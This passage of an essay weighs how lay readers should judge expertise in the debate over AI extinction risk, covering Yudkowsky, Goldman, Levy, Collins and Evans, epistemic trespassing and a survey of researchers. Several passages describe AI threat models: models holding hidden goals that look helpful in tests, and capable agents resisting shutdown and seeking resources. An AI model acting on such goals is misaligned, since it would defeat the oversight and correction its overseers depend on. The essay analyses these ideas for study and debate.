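Each step the reader checks narrows the ratio between the two columns, but credentials stop mattering only when the reader has checked all five. This fits both the formula and Yudkowsky's concession. People who quote the title of his essay at critics of his schooling are often talking about the case where all five steps have been checked, while the critics usually have in mind a case where some have not.

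These figures are the chances that the argument holds, but its conclusion might be true even if the argument fails. If the conclusion has a one in five chance of being true in that case, the figures for a reader who has checked three steps become 0.85 and 0.49, which is a smaller but still large gap. An outsider can close it without earning a degree. If an engineer whom the reader trusts vouches for the two technical steps at 0.9 each, the chance that the outsider's argument holds also rises to 0.81.

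The steps that lay readers can't check, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about how training shapes a model's goals, often matter most.

### Objections to the reply

A commenter on the essay complained that nothing in it supported the asymmetry, and that rearranging some of the words would give an equally plausible argument that authority screens off evidence. This is partly right. The formula follows from the direction of the arrows, which Yudkowsky defends only briefly, adding "(In theory!)". If the truth led to the expert's belief and the belief led to the argument, the same algebra would make the argument uninformative to anyone who knew what the expert believed. Some experts do work in that order. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness at a glance and think of reasons only when writing up the notes. A colleague who reads the notes learns more from the diagnosis than from the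 reasons.

Hired advocates also start with the conclusion, but because of a fee rather than an experience. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines two people writing about which of two boxes contains a diamond. One is curious, studies the signs on both boxes and writes down a probability at the end. The other works for whichever owner pays more and writes the conclusion first, so that conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more.

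The arrows describe how a particular speaker came to believe something, and that description may be wrong. If a reader can verify a deductive proof and all its premises, the conclusion must be true whichever way the arrows point. With any weaker argument, the reader has some reason to ask about the speaker's history and motives. Yudkowsky's early change of mind suggests that his belief did follow from arguments. But by 2025 he had held it for about two decades, and he wrote the book to persuade people.

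Other commenters noticed that "the argument" in the diagram covers both the argument that convinced the expert and the one that the expert passes on. One pointed out that the second is often a small fraction of the first. An honest specialist who writes for the public leaves out most of what he knows, so even after reading his article, you can infer from his belief that the parts he left out didn't change his mind.

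A partisan leaves out facts that hurt their case. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in September 2007 in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. In his example, a clever salesman wants you to buy a box that may contain a diamond. He isn't allowed to lie, but he can leave things out. He points to a blue stamp on the box, which is more common on boxes that contain diamonds. The remedy, according to a summary that MinibearRex (2011) reposted, is to consider what he could have told you but didn't.

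Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose there are four possible signs, each of which appears on 60 per cent of the boxes with diamonds and 40 per cent of the empty ones, and you start out thinking a diamond is as likely as not. If you count only the blue stamp, your estimate rises to 60 per cent. But a salesman who had other good signs would have mentioned them. If you conclude that the other three are missing, the odds become 1.5 × (2/3)³, or about 0.44 to 1, and your estimate falls to 31 per cent. *Biased information as anti-information* reaches a similar result with a statistical model in which a listener who hears a weak argument from a selective source rationally moves away from its conclusion.

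You can only reason like this if you know there were four signs. Someone new to AI doesn't know which findings a book should discuss, so they can't notice that one is missing. Specialists can, which is a good reason to read them. A lay reader's best substitute is to read the author's opponents, who are keen to point out what the author left out. Credentials help with only part of this problem, because a well-read specialist will leave out less through ignorance than an amateur will, but perhaps just as much through partisanship.

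Even an argument that leaves nothing out may contain a mistake that skilled writing makes hard to see. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the blogger dkl9 (2023) replies that making a convincing case takes work, and that a clever person with ordinary resources can't do it for many false claims. A convincing argument is therefore some evidence, though how much depends on how often false claims have one. Suppose a reader initially gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, and nine in ten true claims of that kind have a convincing argument. If only one in ten false claims has one, a convincing argument should raise the reader's estimate to 50 per cent. If clever writers can make convincing arguments for six in ten false claims, the estimate should rise only to 14 per cent.

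In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), Alexander argued that logical debate helps people who are right more than it helps people who are wrong, whereas violence and rhetoric help both equally. He added that this holds in ideal conditions, "which may or may not ever happen in real life" (quoted in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*). In a later post, carried by Play Podcasts, he wondered whether debate favors the wrong side on some issues. Debates about AI risk are some way from ideal conditions. Yudkowsky has been making his case for most of his adult life, while most of the researchers who disagree with him have other jobs, so he ought to be better at arguing about AI risk than they are, whoever is right.

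### Readers who can't tell

Alexander also made the most awkward objection to the reply, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay that wasn't about AI. He first posted it in January 2013 and reposted it in 2019 on his blog Slate Star Codex. In it, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky as a young man. Velikovsky rewrote ancient history to fit his theories about planetary catastrophes, and Alexander found him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him as well, and this continued for several more rounds.

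Alexander got out of this by reading other cranks. They were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, and they contradicted one another. One traced Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Since at least some of these arguments had to be wrong, and all of them had seemed practically proven, Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning the subject, so he decided to believe the professors. He now refuses to change his mind about the Early Bronze Age however good an argument sounds. He points out that this is correct Bayesian reasoning, because if false arguments sound just as convincing to you as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true.

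Screening off doesn't help a reader who can't tell how good the argument is, because you need to know that before you can use the formula to decide what to believe.

Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and says he trusts his own reason in most other cases. He also admits a drawback, which is that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Defenders of Yudkowsky would say that he made such a discovery. A sceptic could answer that Velikovsky's admirers said the same of Velikovsky. The sceptic could also use Alexander's essay as a reason to ignore Alexander's own estimate of the risk.

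A reader who isn't sure whether the policy applies to them on AI can repeat Alexander's experiment by reading Yudkowsky and Soares, then the reply by Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize, then a defender's answer to that. If each one seems unanswerable until they read the next, they have learned that they can't put much trust in their own sense of conviction on this subject, and they should defer to the experts. Deferring worked for Alexander because archaeologists agree about Velikovsky, but Turing laureates disagree about whether AI could cause extinction.

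### Choosing between experts

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another when they disagree. He was less pessimistic than the philosopher John Hardwig, who had earlier called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman argued that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a belief may still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. He discussed five possible sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, assessments by people qualified to judge the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

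Goldman would expect a lay reader to have trouble using the arguments to choose between Yudkowsky and LeCun, who dismisses fears of extinction. He calls a statement esoteric if only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether it is true. Experts' arguments are full of esoteric premises, so a novice will seldom be justified in accepting a conclusion directly from the argument. But a novice can still get some evidence from how the debate goes. If LeCun had a rebuttal for every point of Yudkowsky's, and Yudkowsky had none for LeCun's, that would be some sign that LeCun knew more, even to someone who couldn't judge the rebuttals. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick and smooth answers, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too.

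Counting the experts on each side looks easier, but the count can mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. To see how much a second believer adds, let *X* and *Y* stand for two people's believing a claim *H*. The evidence from both together has a strength of

[P(*X* | *H*) ÷ P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) ÷ P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)]

The first bracket is the evidence from *X* alone. If *Y* follows *X* blindly, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and *Y* adds nothing. *Y* also adds nothing if *Y* follows only 40 per cent of the time, as long as *Y* is just as likely to follow when *X* is wrong as when *X* is right. Suppose *X* believes 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, and you start at even odds. Learning that *X* believes the claim raises your probability to 80 per cent. A hundred blind followers don't change that,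 but one equally reliable person who reached the same conclusion independently raises it to 94 per cent.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but objects that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle behind it isn't true in general. Blind following is also the extreme case, and a person's agreement can count for something even if they are only partly independent. Someone who learns an argument from Yudkowsky, looks for flaws he missed and finds none has added some evidence. A reader who counts the people on each side needs to know how many of them checked the argument this way, and how many picked up the opinion from their friends or supervisors.

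Credentials favour LeCun. Goldman treats a degree or a post as a sign that established experts found the holder competent, which makes it another form of agreement among experts. But the Turing Award doesn't settle whom the reader should believe, because LeCun shared it with Bengio, who praised Yudkowsky's book.

Interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. LeCun worked for Meta, which builds AI, for more than a decade and then founded an AI company. Yudkowsky's nonprofit is funded by donors, many of whom share his fears, and he has a book to sell. LeCun probably has much more money at stake. But Goldman says interests should decide the matter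 only when one expert is compromised, the other isn't and the novice has nothing else to go on. Those conditions aren't all met here.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to judge a claim that only experts can judge today. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can check it now, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it that day by looking up. A forecaster who is repeatedly right in this way must know something, even if the novice has no idea how. The claim that superintelligence will kill everyone could not be confirmed this way until it was too late, so a reader has to look at the two men's other predictions.

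### Levy's doubts

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are the right ones, but argues that novices can't use them as Goldman intended, because each requires the expertise that novices lack. In a debate, a well-prepared speaker will always outshine a genuine expert who isn't also a skilled debater. Consensus counts only if the experts are suitably independent, and outsiders can't easily judge that, because good scientists constantly depend on one another. A biologist, for example, rightly accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. Credentials don't distinguish the sides in long-running disputes. Climate sceptics could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

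Levy's doubts about track records apply to LeCun. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the new ones work, you know that he can replace brake pads, but not that you needed new ones. LeCun's early neural networks learned to read handwriting, which is excellent evidence that he can build such systems. But a novice can't easily tell how much of that skill carries over to judging whether a far more capable system would be dangerous.

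Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges a question in another field where they lack competence. Levy argues that a novice who picks the winner of a lasting dispute between experts is doing much the same thing with even less knowledge. He thinks people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities and scientific prizes will extend that trust to LeCun, while someone who has read LessWrong for years and found it sensible will extend it to Yudkowsky. Both are checking credentials and track records as they understand them, and reminding them to check more carefully won't make them agree. Levy would rather help reliable sources reach more people and make the usual signs of expertise harder to fake.

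Levy may overstate the case. He allows that the criteria weed out some bad sources, and explains that if they could settle a dispute, people would usually have settled it already. That is a good reason to expect little from them in the remaining disputes, which certainly include the one about AI risk. But a reader doesn't have to pick a winner. Suppose one speaker puts the chance of a catastrophe at 95 per cent and another at 1 per cent, and a reader who finds the second far more credible gives their opinions weights of one tenth and nine tenths. The weighted average is about 10 per cent. If the weights are three tenths and seven tenths, it is 29 per cent. Levy could rightly say that choosing between these weights takes expertise too, but either figure is high enough for the reader to want someone competent to investigate.

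A confident crank could exploit the same arithmetic, so readers need a reason to give a speaker even one tenth of the weight. A degree is one reason, and attention from specialists, which Yudkowsky has received, is another.

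## Which kind of expertise the question calls for

Readers who want to rely on competent people still have to decide which kind of competence matters. Brooks wanted to hear from people who build AI systems. A philosopher might reply that much of the dispute is about concepts, and a safety researcher might reply that most builders have never studied the danger. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans usefully distinguish people who can do a specialist's work from people who can only discuss it competently.

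### Doing the work and discussing it

In the mid-1990s Collins began spending long periods with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. By the end of the decade he was having technical arguments with them, although he could not run their experiments or, according to a book review in American Scientist, work through the mathematics. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, called this ability interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to add to the field itself.

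*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins said that the team had learned too little about noise from a 40-metre prototype to build the $100 million machines with confidence, an argument he got from a disaffected LIGO scientist. Barish replied that the prototype already measured movements about as finely as LIGO needed, and that doing the same over a longer distance was engineering. Collins knew enough to see that this might settle the matter, but he couldn't have tested his doubts himself. People who argue about whether lessons from today's AI models will hold for much more powerful ones are in a similar position, except that nobody has built the more powerful models yet.

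Collins and Evans suggest that someone like Collins, who only ever talks with practitioners, can, in principle, become as fluent as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone, and can make technical judgements just as well. They test this with an imitation game, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. In 2007 they ran the game with blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about seeing. They expected to find where the claim failed and were surprised when they didn't.

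If Collins and Evans are right, a person who has never trained a model could judge claims about training as well as an engineer can. But that person would have to talk with engineers for years and keep doing so, because they think this kind of expertise decays without contact. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a page of notes on their 2007 book, ranks knowledge from a field's own literature below interactional expertise, since a reader may not know which papers the field considers important. Machine learning is especially hard to learn from reading because it changes quickly and companies keep many of their methods secret.

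Yudkowsky may well have interactional expertise in machine learning. His institute is in Berkeley, near many of the researchers, and he has argued with some of them for years. But nobody seems to have tested him with an imitation game, and Collins and Evans warn against using their term to admit someone to a technical debate before establishing that the person has the ability. Leahy has contributory expertise in machine learning, and Bostrom has it in philosophy. Soares has something in between, which Collins and Evans call referred expertise. Their example is the manager of a large scientific project, who can't do most of the work but knows from a related field what it takes. As a former software engineer, Soares knows how programs go wrong, which helps somewhat with machine learning, but he was used to programs that people had written line by line.

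None of these abilities requires a degree. After the Chernobyl disaster, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and government scientists were reluctant to take advice from the sheep farmers there. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, and had long farmed near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. Collins and Evans count them as contributory experts who in some respects knew more than the scientists. Yudkowsky's defenders could cite the farmers against critics of his schooling. The example would be less useful against Brooks, because the farmers had the kind of practical experience he looks for.

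A spokesperson also has to translate between specialists and the public, or between two groups of specialists. Collins and Evans think a translator needs interactional expertise in each field, while contributory expertise is useful but optional. That seems a fair standard for Yudkowsky and Soares, who mostly explain a danger and don't offer a new way to train models. In *On interactional expertise* (2004), the philosophers Selinger and Mix objected that Collins had stretched the category so far that activists, journalists, critics and sociologists all had the same standing. Their objection matters here because a technology reporter who has covered AI laboratories for ten years may meet the standard as easily as Yudkowsky does. Collins may have become stricter. A reviewer quoted in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* reads his 2014 book as denying specialist status to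 anyone outside the scientific community.

### Five questions in one

The argument for extinction combines at least five questions, and a different mix of training helps with each.

| Question | Training that helps | Importance of hands-on experience |
|---|---|---|
| What does training do to a model? | Machine learning | Greatest |
| How fast will abilities grow? | Machine learning, economics, forecasting | Moderate |
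| Will a model's learned goals match the intended ones? | Machine learning, philosophy of mind, evolutionary biology | Great for present models, less for future ones |
| Will capable agents seek power? | Decision theory, economics, philosophy | Small for the theory, greater for applying it |
| How will firms and states respond? | Political science, economics, law, history | Small |

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends partly on how gradient descent works, which anyone can learn from a textbook. It also depends on a claim that no textbook settles, that engineers won't be able to correct the goals a model acquires in training. People learn how well corrections work largely by making them. Published papers tend to describe only the attempt that worked, but an engineer who has trained an unwanted behavior out of a model also knows how many attempts failed first, what else the correction damaged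 and whether the behavior came back on unfamiliar inputs.

Collins and Evans also found that scientists just outside a specialism often become certain about a result before the specialists do, because they hear about it in simplified form. This is a reason to be wary of anyone who has never trained a model but is nearly certain what training will do, whether they predict disaster or safety.

Hands-on experience is less decisive for questions about the speed of AI progress. Practitioners know which problems are holding them up now, but an intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose AI's abilities first take a year to double. Ten doublings would take about four and a half years if each took 20 per cent less time than the one before, and about 26 years if each took 20 per cent more. Economists study how quickly research gets harder as a field uses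 up its easy discoveries, so they can help judge which figure is closer. A machine learning researcher can say whether AI is taking over the parts of the work that cause delays.

Philosophers can help most with the third and fourth questions. If a model is helpful in tests and harmful elsewhere, it may have a hidden goal, a badly learned version of the right goal, or only habits that don't amount to a goal. Before experimenters can tell these apart, someone has to say what would count as having a goal, which philosophers of mind have argued about for decades. Defenders of the extinction argument often compare training with natural selection, which favoured people who had children but still produced people who use contraception. A biologist can judge whether the comparison describes evolution accurately, but judging whether the two processes are similar enough for the comparison to hold requires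 knowledge of gradient descent.

The fourth question is about instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to adopt the same intermediate ones. A machine with the goal of curing a disease and one with the goal of winning at chess would both do better if nobody switched them off and if they had more computers. So you might expect a capable agent to protect itself and acquire resources even if you don't know its final goal. People can follow this reasoning, or look for gaps in it, without ever having trained a model. But the reasoning applies only to systems that plan towards goals over long periods, and machine learning researchers are better placed to say which systems do.

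In a post quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), LeCun replied to this argument that evolution built the drive for control into humans and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. He also mocked the idea of a robot that destroys everything between itself and a cup of coffee, because its designers would have to be extremely talented yet too careless to add obvious safeguards. His remark about evolution doesn't answer the argument that the drive can appear without anyone building it in. His experience counts in favour of his prediction that engineers would add safeguards, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would work on a machine cleverer than its designers.

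Training a model teaches a person little about how governments behave. Levy similarly argues that someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve is usually not competent to judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. An engineer may be right that an AI system is dangerous and still have no idea whether a treaty to stop it would hold. People who have worked inside AI companies, like Coxon, do know something about how those companies make decisions.

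Almost nobody is competent in all five areas, so almost anyone who gives a single probability of extinction, whether a Turing Award winner or a blogger, is relying on some judgements from outside their own field.

### Trespassing and its defences

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) gave that name to experts' judging another field's questions when they lack either the evidence that field has gathered or the skills to interpret it. Ballantyne's first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne thinks subtler cases are common because many questions are "hybridized", meaning that answering them takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. The five questions above make extinction by AI a clear example of a hybridized question.

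Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they are trespassing have a reason to be less confident unless they have a good defence. He considers three defences they might give: that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own field's evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over.

People on both sides of the AI debate use the first defence. A philosopher can say that engineers have no evidence about superintelligence because nobody has built one, and an engineer can dismiss philosophy as speculation. Ballantyne accepts this defence when the field being dismissed is astrology. *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, a LessWrong post, objects that the example convinces only people who already think astrology is worthless, and that a psychologist could dismiss religion or critical theory in the same way. Ballantyne does ask for good reasons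 before anyone dismisses a field, but a trespasser is badly placed to judge those reasons. As for the second defence, if one field had conclusive evidence about AI risk, it would be hard to explain why so many informed people are still arguing.

Yudkowsky depends heavily on the third defence. He became known for teaching general methods of reasoning, and part of his appeal is the idea that mastering them lets someone think clearly about almost anything. Ballantyne reviews experiments on whether skills transfer. In one, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and when the researchers changed its depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than the others. But the two shooting tasks were very similar. Psychologists have found much less evidence that skills transfer between very different subjects, and the education researcher Deanna Kuhn reports that students who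 learn critical thinking mostly fail to use it outside the setting where they learned it.

Skills can also transfer when they shouldn't. In another study, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, and one boy explained that he just had to add. A philosopher who treats a neural network as a perfectly rational agent may be making the same kind of mistake, and so may an engineer who treats a superintelligence as the next version of a familiar product.

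Ballantyne suggests several ways to avoid trespassing. One is to make a conditional claim and let another field judge whether the condition holds. A philosopher can say that a system with long-term goals and great abilities will probably seek power, and let machine learning researchers decide whether any system fits that description. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also conditional, but its only condition is that someone builds the system. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to answer the other questions themselves, and most of those are outside any field in which they have worked. Another way is to collaborate with someone from the other field who can test the claim.

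Strictly speaking, a trespasser must have a field of their own, as Bostrom, Pinker and LeCun do. In *Epistemic neighbors*, Watson (2022) uses "kibitzers" for commentators whom nobody recognises as highly competent in anything. The名 term comes from spectators at chess games who have an opinion on every move but have never risked playing in a tournament. It fits Yudkowsky only if AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, isn't a field, since he has worked on it for over twenty years and specialists in it discuss his work.

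Watson also thinks Ballantyne is too suspicious of people who cross boundaries. A haematologist in charge of a patient's care may overrule an oncologist's advice to do a bone marrow transplant because the patient can't get enough nutrition to qualify for one. The haematologist doesn't claim to be an oncologist but knows enough medicine to see a problem the oncologist missed. Watson calls such people epistemic neighbours. An alignment theorist and an engineer who trains models could be neighbours in this sense, each able to notice some of the other's mistakes. Watson also cites a company that posted 21 problems online after its own chemists had failed to solve them, and outsiders solved just over a third. But the company could check the solutions, which is harder to do with predictions about superintelligence.

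Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, partly defend trespassers, arguing that people have the skills and evidence to judge questions outside their field more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they say a trespasser must also know whom to defer to and how far, which means taking the state of a debate seriously and being suitably cautious about dissenting from it. They call this sense the guardrails, and say that it comes mostly from long experience in a field, so trespassers almost never have it. Yudkowsky's near-certainty about what training will do looks like a failure of this kind. He has a better claim to know the guardrails in alignment, although he helped to set some of them.

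In a new crisis, there may be little settled knowledge for outsiders to learn before they comment. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that people with expertise in other fields may have a duty to speak up about a new virus, though it would be irresponsible for them to do the same about vaccination. Similar reasoning could apply to early warnings about AI, since Yudkowsky had hardly any established specialists to defer to when he began writing about superintelligence. That excuse has weakened as more researchers have taken up the subject.

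The charge of trespassing also assumes that somebody has the relevant expertise. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which needn't match the boundaries of a discipline, and says that an expert needs enough evidence and skill to answer them. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Its members were experts on the AI of their day. By Ballantyne's definition, that alone didn't make them experts on a question about 2050, though the word "AI" may have made the question seem to belong to their field. Perhaps nobody in 2009 had enough evidence or skill to answer it. If so, either the panel was trespassing as much as any philosopher, or nobody was.

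### Famous people in the headlines

Newspapers gave a good deal of space to people with no expertise in any of the relevant fields. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, cites James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, who told an interviewer asking about existential risk that he had warned people in 1984 and they hadn't listened. Boyd calls him an epistemic trespasser, and few people would disagree. Boyd also criticizes Paul Christiano, a researcher with good credentials, for putting the chance of catastrophe soon after human-level AI at perhaps 50 per cent without explaining the number. Boyd says the public can't tell experts from trespassers if the experts don't give reasons. This is a little hard on Christiano because, although the number spread much further than his explanation, he had written at length about how such a catastrophe might happen.

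Vassilis Galanos, a social scientist who studies expectations about AI, makes the fullest version of this complaint. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2018), he traces public warnings by prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs from 2014 to 2018. He calls these people "expanding experts" because they had undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. He follows their statements from the press into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He notes that AI experts were generally absent from these debates and recommends that policymakers bring them in.

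If Galanos is right, famous outsiders influenced governments more than their knowledge of AI justified. That would be a fault in how governments took advice, and it wouldn't show that the outsiders were wrong. His remedy would help most with questions about how models work and how quickly they are improving. AI experts would add much less on how states should respond. They also disagreed about long-run risk, so officials would still have had to choose which of them to invite.

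### The wrong experts

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks AI developers are often the wrong people to ask. He says most experts on AI aren't experts on AI safety, just as most software developers aren't experts on cybersecurity. Similarly, he says someone who knows everything about cement may not know where a building's emergency exits should go. AI researchers usually specialise in one branch, such as computer vision, and he sees no reason to think this makes them experts in the others. He also rejects the complaint that safety researchers don't write code, saying you don't have to work in a laboratory to understand the danger of a pandemic caused by a biological weapon.

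The cement example is a good reply to anyone who thinks LeCun's work on neural networks settles the matter. The laboratory example is weaker. People outside laboratories know that pandemics are dangerous because there have been many. To find out how hard it would be to make a particular virus spread more easily, they would have to ask someone who has worked with viruses, and the disputed claims about training are closer to that kind of question.

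Yampolskiy also wants readers to discount public intellectuals, on either side, who have no formal training in the area. Applied consistently, his rule would count against Yudkowsky, who has no formal training in any field, and against most of the people who founded the study of AI safety, because there was nowhere to train in it when they began.

A sceptic can reply that Yampolskiy has chosen experts who already agree with him. People often take up AI safety because they are worried about AI, and those who decide that the danger is imaginary tend to find other work. He makes the problem worse by defining denial of AI risk as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, and by saying that the AI safety community has a consensus about superintelligence. He adds that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. On that view, anyone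 who reads about AI risk and disagrees either isn't intelligent or hasn't read the best work.

The reply has limits, since people who specialise in a danger usually believe in it. Seismologists believe that earthquakes happen, and this doesn't make geologists who have never studied earthquakes better judges of the danger. The comparison is imperfect, though, because earthquakes have been observed and superintelligence hasn't yet. A better defence of Yampolskiy is that people can work in AI safety without being pessimists. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with the same title, mentions the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thought there was a 90 per cent chance that things would go well by default. If the field includes people like Shah, working in it doesn't determine a person's estimate of the risk, even if it does rule out an estimate of zero.

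The same survey quotes Michael Littman, a computer scientist who in 2015 doubted that anyone could yet be an expert in the safety of AGI. He compared proposing safety mechanisms for it to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. The survey replies that safety researchers, including Yampolskiy, have published a great deal, but the amount they have published doesn't prove expertise. Its stronger reply is that AI systems already operate in the world, so researchers have something to study. Littman's objection has weakened as those systems have become more capable, and it never gave a reason to prefer the opinions of people who work on AI but not on its safety.

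### What 111 experts knew

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to find out whether they know the arguments that some of them reject. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about risk.

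About 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 per cent of the sample agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37 per cent knew a little about it. Some who didn't know the term may still have thought of the idea, since 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

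The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas such as scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves). Of those who knew about scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

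His sample can't support strong conclusions. Only about one person in ten replied, and people who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. There were also very few of them, apparently only seven, since their average scores on the nine statements are all exact sevenths, apart from rounding. They knew the safety terms and were very worried, so they could account for part of the pattern across the whole sample. That pattern isn't strong. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

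Even a strong correlation in a large sample wouldn't show who is right. People may become worried because they read the literature, as Field suggests, or read it because they are worried. Sceptics may have looked at a few papers, found them weak and stopped before they learned the vocabulary. In a survey about astrology, believers could probably define more terms than sceptics could.

A small experiment in Field's survey counts against his explanation. Each respondent read one of four short passages. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, whose AI textbook was mentioned earlier. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI, for comparison. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no significant effect from the passages. If sceptics simply hadn't met the arguments, a clear summary from a respected colleague would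 probably persuade some of them. But a few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

Safety researchers, in turn, knew less than the others about the harder ideas from machine learning, such as Markov random fields, a way of representing which variables in a system depend directly on one another. To learn whether knowledge makes people more or less worried, researchers would need to survey many people who know both machine learning and AI safety well, and ask what they thought before they learned the second subject.

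## Missing papers and the judgement of peers

A publication record is evidence of qualities in a researcher that a lay reader can't easily test. Referees look for mistakes, so a researcher with many refereed papers has survived a good deal of criticism. Referees also ask how a paper relates to earlier work, so that researcher probably knows the earlier work. If other people build on the results, the results are useful to someone besides their author.

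You can infer much less from a publication record about questions that the papers don't address. A referee who approves a proof about probability hasn't judged whether AI will kill everyone. A missing record is also ambiguous, because the work may be poor, it may fall between two fields, or the researcher may never have submitted it. Somebody competent has to read the work to find out which. In 2016, a dozen specialists read some of MIRI's work.

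### What MIRI's researchers published

MIRI's researchers and their collaborators had published several refereed papers by then, mostly on logic and game theory. In one, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein solved a version of the grain of truth problem, the problem of how players learning about one another can each treat the others' real strategies as possible from the start.

The paper in the most prestigious venue came later, in 2020, when *The Journal of Philosophy* published "Cheating Death in Damascus", by the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Soares. In the story behind the title, Death predicts which city a man will be in tomorrow and waits for him there. The man is in Damascus, but if he decides to flee to Aleppo, he has reason to expect Death there instead. Under causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects, he has no stable choice. Levinstein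 and Soares defend functional decision theory, under which he should choose the best output for his decision procedure, given that Death's prediction depends on the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares had already set out the theory in a long preprint, announced in *MIRI's November 2017 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2017).

The journal's approval is good evidence that Soares can do philosophy that other philosophers take seriously, but it is hardly any evidence about whether he is right about gradient descent, which the paper doesn't discuss.

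These works went through very different checks before release:

| Kind of work | Example | Usual check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | "Cheating Death in Damascus", *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 | Specialist referees, often several rounds |
| Conference paper | "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2016 | Several referees, usually one round |
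| Workshop paper | "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 2016 | Lighter refereeing |
| Book chapter | Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008 | The book's editors, sometimes referees |
| Technical report or preprint | "Logical Induction", 2016; "Functional Decision Theory", 2017 | Whatever the authors arrange |
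| Forum post | Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong | None, though readers can object in the comments |

A technical report may contain better work than a conference paper, but a reader who can't follow the mathematics has less reason to trust the report.

### Karnofsky's critique

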